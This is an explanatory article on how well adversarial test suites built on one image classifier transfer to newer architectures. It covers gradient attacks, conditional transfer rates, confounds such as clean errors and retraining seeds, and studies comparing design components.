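# Do adversarial test suites still find faults after a neural network's architecture changes?

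## What is an adversarial test suite, and what changes between architecture versions?

An adversarial test suite is a set of inputs that make a neural network fail, which developers store to rerun on later versions. Suppose a team's image classifier is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and the team stores 1,000 images that the network mislabels but a person would label correctly. The team later replaces the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, and reruns the images. The new network still mislabels 75 of them.

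Those numbers are close to real ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50. A standard iterated attack succeeded on 99.6% of them, and a vision transformer mislabelled 7.5% of the same altered images. The transformer may be harder to fool, or the images may have depended on quirks of the ResNet-50, in which case a new search on the transformer would find another 1,000 failures. We can't tell which from the stored images alone. The source network is the one on which the team built the tests, and the target network is the one on which it later runs them.

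### How a gradient attack builds a test

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of a fixed list of labels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network gives each label a probability, and a loss function $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

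Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes this gradient in one pass, so anyone who has the weights can run the attack. An attack that uses the tested network's own gradients is called a white-box attack.

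The simplest one takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any one value. In one demonstration on the network GoogLeNet, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the network's answer. Small changes suffice because their effects add up across inputs. If a unit sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack can shift the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, and an image has many inputs.

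One step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide a short distance away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point within the budget and treated the result as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that stuck:

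$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε set to 8, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Without the projection, a pixel value could change by 14. They also restarted the search 100,000 times around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not find inputs with much higher loss, though it does not rule out rare ones.

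Kurakin and colleagues point out that neither attack is sure to succeed on a given image. To build a suite, the team has to run the source network on the attacked images and keep the ones it gets wrong. The source network therefore fails its own suite 100% of the time by construction, so almost any other network will look better by comparison.

### Other origins of a suite

Software testers have long used fuzzers, programs that repeatedly mutate inputs and keep the mutants that trigger something new. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, where "coverage" means some measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the inputs have exercised. It found inputs on which a network disagreed with a copy of itself that stored its numbers at lower precision, which is already a small version change. *GIST* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) built 1,000 tests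 per image network with a fuzzer and another 1,000 with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces synthetic pictures. The second method altered a picture's internal features instead of its pixels. For networks that classify film reviews, *GIST* produced about 400 tests per network with a program designed to reword reviews while preserving their grammar and meaning.

A third kind of suite consists of unaltered photographs. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs and removed any for which either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. People then picked clear, unambiguous pictures from the remainder. For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs fell to 8,925 after the network filter, to 1,452 after a step that limited repeats of the same confusion, and to 80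 after the human check. The final set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images, and the researchers estimated human accuracy on it at roughly 90%.

People can also write the tests by hand. Someone testing a review classifier might type some sarcastic praise, check how the network labels it, and reword it until the label is wrong. Or they might use their knowledge of the task to list hard cases, without running any network.

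A test's origin determines how closely it is tied to its source network. PGD computes every pixel change in an image from that network's weights. ImageNet-A used a network only to choose which photographs to keep. A list of hard cases based only on the task has no source network. Tests with looser ties may stay useful longer, but this is a guess that experiments need to check.

Even tests closely tied to one network can make another fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported the first transfer results, on small networks that read handwritten digits. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's answer. One experiment compared three networks. The first had two hidden layers of 100 units. The second had layers of 123 and 456 units and learned from the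 same half of the training data. The third had the same layer sizes as the first but learned from the other half. Tests built on the first network made the second fail on 26.2% of images and the third on 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, these figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on about 3%. In this experiment, the suite found fewer faults after a change of training data than after a change of layer sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect a year later and attributed it to networks learning similar weights for the same task.

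### What a new version may change

A network's architecture consists of many separate design decisions, and an upgrade often changes several at once. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled a transformer in most respects but still used convolutions. Their steps are a useful list of the changes after which a test suite may still need to find faults.

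They first changed the depth, or number of layers. A ResNet's layers come in blocks grouped into four stages, and they changed the number of blocks per stage from ResNet-50's 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 3, 3, 9 and 3. Next they changed the input stem, the first operation on the raw pixels. The original stem slides a 7×7 filter over the image in overlapping positions, while the replacement cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches, much as a vision transformer does. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) made the reverse change, replacing a vision transformer's patch stem with a short stack of ordinary 3×3 convolutions. Changing the stem is interesting for gradient-built tests because every pixel change has to pass through it.

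Liu and colleagues then gave each channel its own spatial filter and increased the first stage's width, the number of parallel channels in a layer, from 64 to 96. They enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 7×7, so that each unit draws on a larger patch of its input. They changed the activation function, the nonlinear rule applied between layers, from ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) to the smoother GELU. They also replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Both rescale activations to a standard mean and variance, but batch normalisation calculates the mean and variance over many images during training, whereas layer normalisation uses a single image.

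They kept the residual connections throughout. A residual block adds a learned correction to its input, so one path through the network carries the signal forward unchanged, and the gradient has a matching path back. Another upgrade might add, remove or rearrange these connections.

The largest change is to a different family of architecture, such as from a convolutional network to a vision transformer. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine each patch with a weighted mixture of all the others, starting in the first layer. Apart from the splitting step, its design assumes almost nothing specific to images.

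Accuracy is a poor guide to how much any of these changes affects old tests. Swapping ReLU for GELU left accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark, at 80.6%, but two networks with that score can fail on different images. Before changing the design, Liu and colleagues also updated the training recipe, with more passes over the data, a different optimiser and heavier distortion of the training images. That alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and all the design changes together then added 3.2 points. A team that releases a new architecture usually changes the training recipe too, so either change could explain a drop in failures on the old suite.

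### The same design, trained again

A team can retrain its ResNet-50 with the same architecture, data and settings but a new seed, the number that determines the random initial weights and the order of the training data. The resulting network will have different weights, different input gradients and somewhat different mistakes, so some of the stored tests will no longer find faults even though the architecture is the same.

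Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack. Seven-step PGD using the network's own gradients made it fail on 50.0% of images, compared with 35.8% when they built the attack on an independently trained copy of the same design. The network already got 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, so using a copy with a different seed removed more than a third of the errors that the attack had added. On handwritten digits, a 40-step attack caused 6.8% errors when built on the network itself, 4.0% when built on a retrained copy and 3.6% when built on a different architecture. Most of the drop therefore came from switching to another network, even one of the same design. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because each result comes from a single network with unusual training, and the experiment changed the network used to build the attack while keeping the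 target fixed, whereas an upgrade changes the target.

Still, it shows why the natural control for an architecture change is the old architecture retrained with a new random seed. Suppose 600 of the team's 1,000 images fool a retrained ResNet-50 and 75 fool the transformer. Of the 925 images that don't fool the transformer, retraining accounts for 400, and the new design, together with any new training recipe, accounts for the other 525. A single retrained copy may give an unusually high or low count, so several are better. Tambon and colleagues trained every architecture they studied with ten seeds.

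### Frozen and regenerated suites

A frozen suite, the kind discussed so far, stays the same when the network changes. For a regenerated suite, the team uses the same method to generate new tests on the new network. Tambon and colleagues give a practical reason for reusing tests, which is that generation has to be repeated for every method and every network, whereas a stored test needs only one run. But teams also use the two kinds of suite to answer different questions.

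| | Frozen suite | Regenerated suite |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Run the same stored inputs on every version | Repeat the same search on each new version |
| Can show | Which known failures remain, case by case | How often the search still finds failures in the new network |
| Cannot show | How many other failures the new network has | What became of the old failures; what a stronger search would find |
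| Cost per version | One run of the network per test | A full search per test |

The gap between the two answers can be very wide. Mądry and colleagues also built tests on an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and ran them on the attack-resistant one. If the ordinary copy is the old version and the resistant one the new, this is a frozen suite, and the new version failed on 14.0% of it, barely above its 12.7% on untouched images. By that measure the old weakness had all but gone. The same seven-step attack, regenerated on the new version, made it fail half the time. (The two versions differed in training, not in architecture, but the logic is the same.)

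A regenerated suite can also miss faults if the search that builds it is too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step adversarial examples. Its error rate was 19.6% on a frozen suite built on the original network and 17.9% on a regenerated one-step suite. The original network's error rate on its own tests was 89.4%. Both suites suggested a large improvement, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget had no real resistance to the iterated attack.

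## How is the transfer of a test suite measured?

The simplest way to score a frozen suite is to run every stored test on the new network and report the share it gets wrong. People who design attacks call this the attack success rate, because every error is a success for the attacker. For a suite of $n$ altered images $x_i^{adv}$ with true labels $y_i$, and a new network $f_{new}$, the raw success rate is

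$$R = \frac{\#\{i : f_{new}(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\}}{n}$$

Wang and colleagues use this formula throughout the benchmark in which a vision transformer mislabelled 7.5% of the images built on a ResNet-50. The formula counts an image as a transferred failure even if the new network would have mislabelled it without the attack. *NatADiff* (2025) shows the effect by also reporting each network's error rate on unaltered images. A large vision transformer, ViT-H, mislabelled 10.5% of the PGD images built on a ResNet-50 and 10.9% of the unaltered images, so the 10.5% is not evidence of transfer. Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, mislabelled 11.8% of the PGD images and 7.6% of the unaltered ones, so ordinary errors probably account for most of its failures too.

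### The conditional transfer rate

A better measure leaves out the images that can't show a transferred failure. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, called the output of an attack a "candidate" adversarial image, since a network may still label it correctly. They were mainly interested in errors on images whose clean originals the network got right. For transfer between two networks, this suggests two conditions. The altered image must have fooled the old network, $f_{old}$, and the new network must label the clean original, $x_i$, correctly. The conditional transfer rate is the share of these images that the new network gets wrong once altered:

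$$T = \frac{\#\{i : f_{old}(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i,\; f_{new}(x_i) = y_i,\; f_{new}(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f_{old}(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i,\; f_{new}(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

The condition that each image must have fooled the old network matters most when reading published results, which often include failed attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients on only 49.2% of images, but the other 508 images were still included in the denominator for every target network. A team that has discarded failed attacks already meets this condition. The team should also have started from images that the old network labelled correctly, because otherwise the alteration may not have caused the failure.

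Definitions still vary, sometimes within a single paper. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) studies attacks on models that link images with text. For retrieval, where the model has to find the caption for an image or the image for a caption, it counts only matches that were correct before the attack and drop out of the top results after it. For visual grounding, where the model marks the region that a phrase describes, an attack succeeds if the new region overlaps too little with the one marked before. This second rule compares the model's two outputs without checking either against the correct answer, so it measures instability more than error.

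Some tests have no clean original, such as the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A and pictures that a generative model produces from scratch. For these, a team can report only a raw rate, and the best available comparison is the new network's error rate on ordinary images of the same classes.

### Targeted tests and the direction of transfer

A network fails an untargeted test if it gives any wrong label, but fails a targeted test only if it gives the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Targeted tests are much harder to transfer, because two networks can both mislabel an image without giving it the same wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which one entrant reported untargeted transfer rates close to or above 90% on many undefended public networks, but concluded that its targeted attack did "not transfer well". Wang and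 colleagues tested untargeted and targeted versions of an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients. The untargeted images fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, 96.8% of the time. The targeted images produced the chosen label 27.2% of the time, even though the targeted search had 300 steps and the untargeted one had 10.

A team can score a targeted suite by counting only the inputs to which the new network assigns the target label, or by counting every input it misclassifies. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the old network classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs, the target label, and the new one classifies them all as billboards. The targeted transfer rate is zero, but the untargeted rate is 100%.

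The transfer rate also depends on direction. For an upgrade, the relevant rate is old-to-new, measured by building tests on the old network and running them on the new one. The new-to-old rate uses different tests and a different denominator, so the two rates need not match. If a search on one network mostly finds patterns peculiar to that network, its tests will transfer poorly, while tests built on the other network may rely on patterns that both share. One network may also be easier to fool. In Wang and colleagues' results, attacks that modify the source network's gradients or training had a median raw rate of 26% from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer and 50% from the transformer to ResNet-50. The attacks used in each direction were different, though, so direction explains an unknown part of the gap. Running the new network's tests on the old one is still useful because it shows which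 of the new network's failures the old one shared and which may have arrived with the upgrade.

### A worked example

A hypothetical suite contains 1,000 altered images, all of which fool the old network. The new network mislabels 300 of them. It also mislabels 120 of the clean originals, including the originals of 110 of those 300 images.

| | New network fails on the altered image | New network passes | Total |
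|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original correct | 190 | 690 | 880 |
| Clean original wrong | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The raw success rate is 300/1,000, or 30%. The conditional rate uses only the top row and is 190/880, or 21.6%. More than a third of the apparent failures are images that the new network already misclassified before anyone altered them. The new network passes 10 images in the bottom row because a change designed to fool the old network happened to push the new one towards the right label.

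Subtracting the clean error rate from the raw rate gives 18%, which is also wrong. It sets the 10 lucky corrections against real failures and divides by all 1,000 images. The exact conditional rate requires results for each image, but totals at least set limits on it. If every test fooled the old network, and $C$ is the new network's error rate on the clean originals, then

$$\frac{R - C}{1 - C} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{R}{1 - C}$$

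with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper never above 1. Here the limits are 20.5% and 34.1%. The lower one assumes that the new network also fails on the altered version of every image it already got wrong. That is usually close to the truth, since a change aimed at causing errors will seldom correct one, so the lower limit is the better guess when a paper gives only totals.

A measure that counts any change of answer, like the grounding rule above, would include the 190 new failures, the 10 corrections and any of the 110 that moved from one wrong label to another, for a total between 200 and 310.

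### Sampling error and controls

A different batch of tests, built in the same way, would give a somewhat different rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 190 failures out of 880 tests, the formula gives 21.6% plus or minus 2.7 points, or roughly 19% to 24%. The formula is unreliable near zero. If none of 1,000 tests fools the new network, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but a suite full of near-copies of one image contains less information than its size suggests. When two networks run the same suite, comparing them on the tests where they disagree is more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

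Published ranges for transfer error rates can overlap too much to show which attack transfers better. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) reports that PGD images built on ResNet-50 caused an error rate of 46.8 ± 3.71% on the deeper ResNet-152, while a different attack, CW, caused 47.3 ± 4.69%.

The interval above is also calculated for two fixed networks. If a team trains the new architecture with five different random seeds, the conditional rates might be 17%, 20%, 22%, 25% and 30%. Adding tests would narrow the interval around each rate but would not change the spread among them. The precision of a claim about an architecture therefore depends on the number of seeds at least as much as on the number of tests.

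Results also vary with the choice of attacks and source networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the mean success rate of transferred attacks on 20 target networks. The means range from 68% to 87%, but the standard deviation for a single target is as high as 17.6 percentage points, so a result from one pair of old and new networks is weak evidence about either design.

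The new network may fail because it is sensitive to any disturbance of that size, whatever the alteration's pattern. A conditional rate can't rule this out, so the team uses random noise as a control. For each of the 880 clean images, they raise or lower every pixel value by ε at random and run the new network on the result. Suppose it fails on 25 of them, or 2.8%. About 19 of the 21.6 percentage points then depend on the pattern. PGD doesn't always use the full budget at every pixel, so shuffling each stored alteration's values among the pixel positions gives a closer match. Noise caused few errors in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, so a large noise effect would suggest a problem with the new network or the test pipeline.

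The retrained copies of the old architecture, which control for an ordinary change of weights, need the same treatment. Each copy makes its own errors on clean inputs, so each has its own denominator.

### Clean errors in a published benchmark

Wang and colleagues' targets included an adversarially trained network, one trained partly on attacked images so that it would learn to resist them. It failed on 40.0% of the FGSM images, 39.7% of the images from I-FGSM (the basic iterated version) and 40.6% of those from MI-FGSM, which also carries over momentum from earlier steps. On an ordinary vision transformer, MI-FGSM was almost twice as successful as I-FGSM, at 14.5% compared with 7.5%. Since the adversarially trained network's failure rate barely changed between attacks, it probably has some cause other than the attack.

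The network comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). *Fast is better than free* trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against one-step attacks from random starting points. The version trained with a budget of 2/255 mislabels 39.1% of clean images, and the version trained with 4/255 mislabels 44.6%. Wang and colleagues don't say which version they used or how it performs on their 1,000 clean images, so we can only estimate how much of the 40% success rate clean errors explain. If they used the 2/255 version, and its usual error rate holds on those images, clean errors could account for about 98% of the failures under each of FGSM and I-FGSM. The lower limit on the conditional rate for I-FGSM is then 1%. If they used the 4/255 version, its usual clean error rate is higher than the whole success rate, so the 1,000 images are presumably easier than average.

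The results for targeted attacks fit this explanation. An ordinary mistake counts as a successful targeted attack only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000 possible labels. The same network scores between 0.0% and 0.3% under all but one of these attacks. This is weaker evidence than the clean error rate, because targeted attacks also transfer poorly to ordinary networks.

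The exception is OPS, an attack that averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of an image. Its raw rate was 45.2% when targeted and 60.9% when untargeted. Even after allowing for clean errors, the untargeted figure implies a conditional rate of at least 30% to 36%, depending on the version of the network. So tests from a ResNet-50 can expose weaknesses in the adversarially trained network. Because the raw rates include clean errors, they make the weak attacks look much closer to OPS than they are.

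The same problem affects averages. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, a gap of 2.6 points. Those averages include the source network, which I-FGSM fools almost every time, and the adversarially trained network, where the success rate is a constant 40%. Without these two networks, the averages are 27.7% for FGSM and 20.0% for I-FGSM, a gap of 7.7 points.

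The same confusion is likely with other resistant networks. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026) label between 50% and 84% of clean images correctly, so a raw success rate could start at 16% to 50% before an attack has any effect. A benchmark can easily avoid this confusion by publishing clean accuracy, as *BlackboxBench* (2023) does. Readers can then work out the limits, provided the clean accuracy comes from the same images as the attack.

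### Settings that change the rate

A transfer rate means little without the perturbation budget, ε, because a larger budget usually causes more failures. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels 60.6% of clean images correctly. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy falls to 45.3% at ε = 1 and 8.2% at ε = 5.

The number of attack steps also affects transfer, and the number that works best on the source network may not work best on the target. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM, a one-step attack, caused errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet images for budgets from 2 to 32, while an iterated attack reached 99.3% at a budget of 16. But the FGSM images transferred somewhat better. The newer benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern on VGG-16, which failed on 54.6% of FGSM images and 36.5% of I-FGSM images. Adding momentum to the iterated attack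 raised its rate to 57.9%. A basic iterated attack therefore produces many tests that work on the source network but may not work on a different one.

One-step attacks such as FGSM can cause a problem that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to an image, and the change is so regular that a network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from it. Networks trained this way scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. If the new version was trained on FGSM images, a low failure rate on an old FGSM suite may come from this shortcut. Kurakin and colleagues advise building one-step tests from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The effect also disappears with iterated attacks.

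Old and new networks often expect images of different sizes. Shrinking a stored test from 299 to 224 pixels across blends neighbouring pixels, so if the attack raised one pixel's value by 16 and lowered the next by 16, the two changes cancel. The test may pass on the new network because of the resizing alone. To check, the team can shrink the stored test, enlarge it again and rerun it on the old network. If the old network gets it right, resizing may have removed the adversarial changes, and a pass on the new network is weak evidence that the new architecture fixed the fault.

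Saving a test to disk can have a similar effect, because attacks produce fractional pixel values and image files store whole numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend saving tests as ordinary image files before measuring transfer. PNG is the safer format for a frozen suite, since JPEG compression discards fine detail.

Two teams can both test "ResNet-50" and get different failure rates because they used different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of trained image networks, has updated its ResNets with weights trained using stronger data augmentation, and that networks with the new weights resist attacks better. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, an ordinary network ranked the true label first for 29.5% of images from a one-step attack with a budget of 16, and placed it among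 its top five guesses for 57.2%. Its failure rate is 70.5% by the first rule and 42.8% by the second.

Many researchers avoid the clean-error problem by keeping only images that every network in the study labels correctly. All targets then share one denominator, and the raw and conditional rates are the same as long as every stored test fooled the source. However, this biases the set towards easy images. Including the adversarially trained network from the last section would discard roughly 40% of a typical set for every target. If a team upgrades regularly, each new version may also remove more images and change the scores of all earlier versions. For a long-lived suite, it is simpler to keep every test and calculate a separate denominator for each version.

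All these rates are accurate only if the stored labels are still right. Small pixel changes rarely alter what a photograph shows, but a generative model can produce an ambiguous picture, and a program that rewords film reviews can turn mild praise into criticism. A new network that classifies the changed input correctly is then counted as failing. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the tests without seeing the stored labels, then remove the kinds of test where their labels differ from the stored ones. Even careful selection leaves some doubt. Human accuracy on ImageNet-A is estimated at roughly 90%, so a network as good as a person would still "fail" about one test in ten.

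### Failures and fault types

The 190 failures in the worked example need not be 190 separate problems. Suppose 150 of them are dogs on grass that the new network labels as sheep, and the other 40 fall into 11 smaller groups. The suite has then exposed about 12 fault types, which are groups of failing inputs that appear to share a cause. If a rival design fails only 60 tests, spread over 20 groups, it has a lower transfer rate but more fault types.

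Tambon and colleagues count types of fault by clustering the inputs that make the new network fail, using each input's features and its true and predicted labels. They compare this to ordinary software testing, where a second test of the same program branch adds little once the first has revealed the bug. The number of clusters depends on the settings of the clustering method, and images in the same cluster may fail for different reasons, so a count of fault types is less reliable than a count of failures. It is more useful for deciding what to repair, while the transfer rate is better for tracking how much of the suite still works. If the unaltered originals are available, the team should first remove inputs whose originals the network also gets wrong, because errors that the alterations did not cause would otherwise form their own clusters.

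### What a transfer report should state

- The exact weights of the old and new networks, their training recipes and the number of seeds.
- The attack, ε, number of steps and whether the tests are targeted, with any resizing and the file format.
- How many attacks the team tried, how many fooled the old network, and how many of those have a clean original that the new network labels correctly.
- The raw rate, the clean error rate on the same images and the conditional rate, with counts.
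- A confidence interval for each network and, separately, the spread across seeds.
- Results for noise of equal size and for retrained copies of the old architecture.
- How many labels people checked and how many they rejected.
- The number of fault types, if the team counted them, and the clustering method.

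## How much of a suite survives a change of depth, width or network family?

How well an old suite survives depends heavily on the attack used to build it. Wang and colleagues attacked one ResNet-50 with dozens of methods, using the same 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255 each time. They ran each set of tests on seven other normally trained networks. The table gives the raw failure rates, in percent, for four of the attacks.

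| Network | Kind | I-FGSM | GRA | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional | 99.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5 | 84.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 33.6 | 83.5 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7 | 81.9 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| Visformer | Mixed | 14.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 | 97.1 |
| Swin | Transformer | 15.7 | 70.9 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
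| PiT | Transformer | 11.7 | 61.9 | 80.8 | 95.3 |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 90.6 |

I-FGSM is the basic iterated attack, and researchers designed the other three, including OPS from the last section, to transfer. GRA averages the gradient over several points near the current image and reduces changes whose direction flips between steps. MEF searches for altered images on which the loss stays high after another small change.

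All four suites look equally good on the ResNet-50, but one makes a ViT fail 7.5% of the time and another 90.6%. A team that checked its suites only on the ResNet-50 would miss this difference. Some of the 7.5% may be images that the ViT gets wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues describe the basic attack as overfitting the source network.

The new network's design also has a fairly regular effect on how often it fails. Under all four attacks, the convolutional networks fail most often and the plain ViT least often, and the seven targets rank in exactly the same order under GRA and MEF. Transformers that borrow from convolutional designs tend to fall in between. One example is Swin, which restricts self-attention to small windows of the image. The gap between designs narrows as the attack improves. VGG-16 fails nearly five times as often as ViT on the I-FGSM tests but only about 9%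 more often on the OPS tests.

A target network won't necessarily fail just because it belongs to the same family as the source. Wang and colleagues also built tests on the ViT, using ten attacks made for transformers, and all ten caused more failures on VGG-16 than on PiT, which is a transformer. One of the attacks, SAPR, shuffles the image patches before each attention layer. Its tests made VGG-16 fail 74.5% of the time and PiT 57.2%. VGG-16 is an old network with a relatively high error rate, and it seems easy to fool whichever network the tests were built on.

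The source network's training also affects how well its tests transfer to other networks. *Defense That Attacks: How Robust Models Become Better Attackers* built tests on small networks from four families and ran them on larger networks from eight, with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. Tests built on the adversarially trained versions transferred better.

### Retraining without a new design

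None of these rates isolates the effect of architecture, because the targets also differ from the source in their random seeds and training recipes. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) provide some of the missing comparisons in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, excluding any trained on extra data or trained to imitate another network. They attacked each network on 5,000 images, using 50-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, half that of Wang and colleagues, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the other networks.

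For each pair of networks, $A$ and $B$, they calculated a score named SAT, for "similarity by attack transferability":

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A) \neq y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

$X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both networks label correctly, $y$ is the true label, and $x_A$ is the image altered to fool $A$. The sum counts each network's failures on images altered to fool the other, and the fraction turns that count into an average percentage. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ is there only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If every test transfers both ways, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

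SAT averages the two directions, so it can hide how often the old network's tests fool the new one, which is the rate that matters for an upgrade. Suppose 30% of the old network's tests fool the new one and 10% of the new network's tests fool the old one. The average is 20% and the score is 3.0, the same as for a pair with 20% each way. One-way scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way scores, so the average is a usable but rough guide to one direction.

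The next table gives Hwang and colleagues' average scores on a log scale, with the equivalent percentages in brackets. These percentages are geometric means, which are somewhat lower than ordinary averages.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a small vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
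| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average is 2.73, or about 15%.

A ResNet-50 suite typically loses about three tests in ten when the team only retrains the network with a new seed. This figure is based on 21 separately trained copies. Continued training does much less damage. On CIFAR-10, a network after 60 passes over the training data scored 4.58 against its final version after 180 passes, which corresponds to about 98% of tests surviving.

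Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more different than training does. Their averages fall in that order, but the training effect is very large. For ResNet-50, the typical rate drops by 43 percentage points when only the training regime changes. Across the 69 architectures it is only a further 11 points lower, and those networks also differ in how their developers trained them. The 43-point drop may overstate the ordinary effect of a new training recipe, because the ResNet-50 regimes included two networks trained with a billion-scale collection of unlabelled images, a kind of training that the researchers had excluded from the main set. If only 15% of a team's old tests still work after an upgrade, the team can't assume that the new architecture is the main reason.

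### Which design changes matter most

To compare design changes, Hwang and colleagues described every network by 13 components. They fitted a regression model that predicted the SAT score of each of the 2,346 pairs from the components on which the two networks differed. Then they shuffled the entries for one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In descending order of importance, the components were:

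1. Base architecture (convolutional, transformer and so on)
2. Stem
3. Input resolution
4. Normalisation layers
5. Hierarchical structure, meaning whether the network shrinks its grid of features in stages
6. Activation function
7. Pooling in the stem
8. Self-attention over the image grid
9. Channel-wise attention, which reweights whole channels
10. Depth-wise convolution, which gives each channel its own filter
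11. Group convolution, which splits the channels into separate groups
12. Pooling of the final features
13. Position of the channel-wise attention

The stem's high rank is surprising. The researchers also sorted the networks into ten clusters by their scores, and networks with similar stems often fell in the same cluster even when they came from different families. ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional network that Liu and colleagues reached by redesigning ResNet-50 step by step, is in a cluster with Swin and other transformers, nearly all of which cut the image into 4×4 patches. The plain transformers with 16×16 patches share a cluster with two networks that have neither convolutional layers nor self-attention after the stem. A ViT with 32×32 patches is in a different cluster, made up mostly of convolutional networks. A suite may therefore lose more of its effectiveness when a ConvNeXt-T replaces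 a ResNet-50 than their shared label "convolutional" suggests.

These importance scores are correlational, since nobody changed one component and retrained the network. All ten networks that the study classes as transformers use layer normalisation and the GELU activation, so the regression has little basis for separating the effects of these two components from the effect of being a transformer. Experiments that change only the normalisation layers give better evidence of that component's effect. Each architecture also has its own training recipe, which is not among the 13 components.

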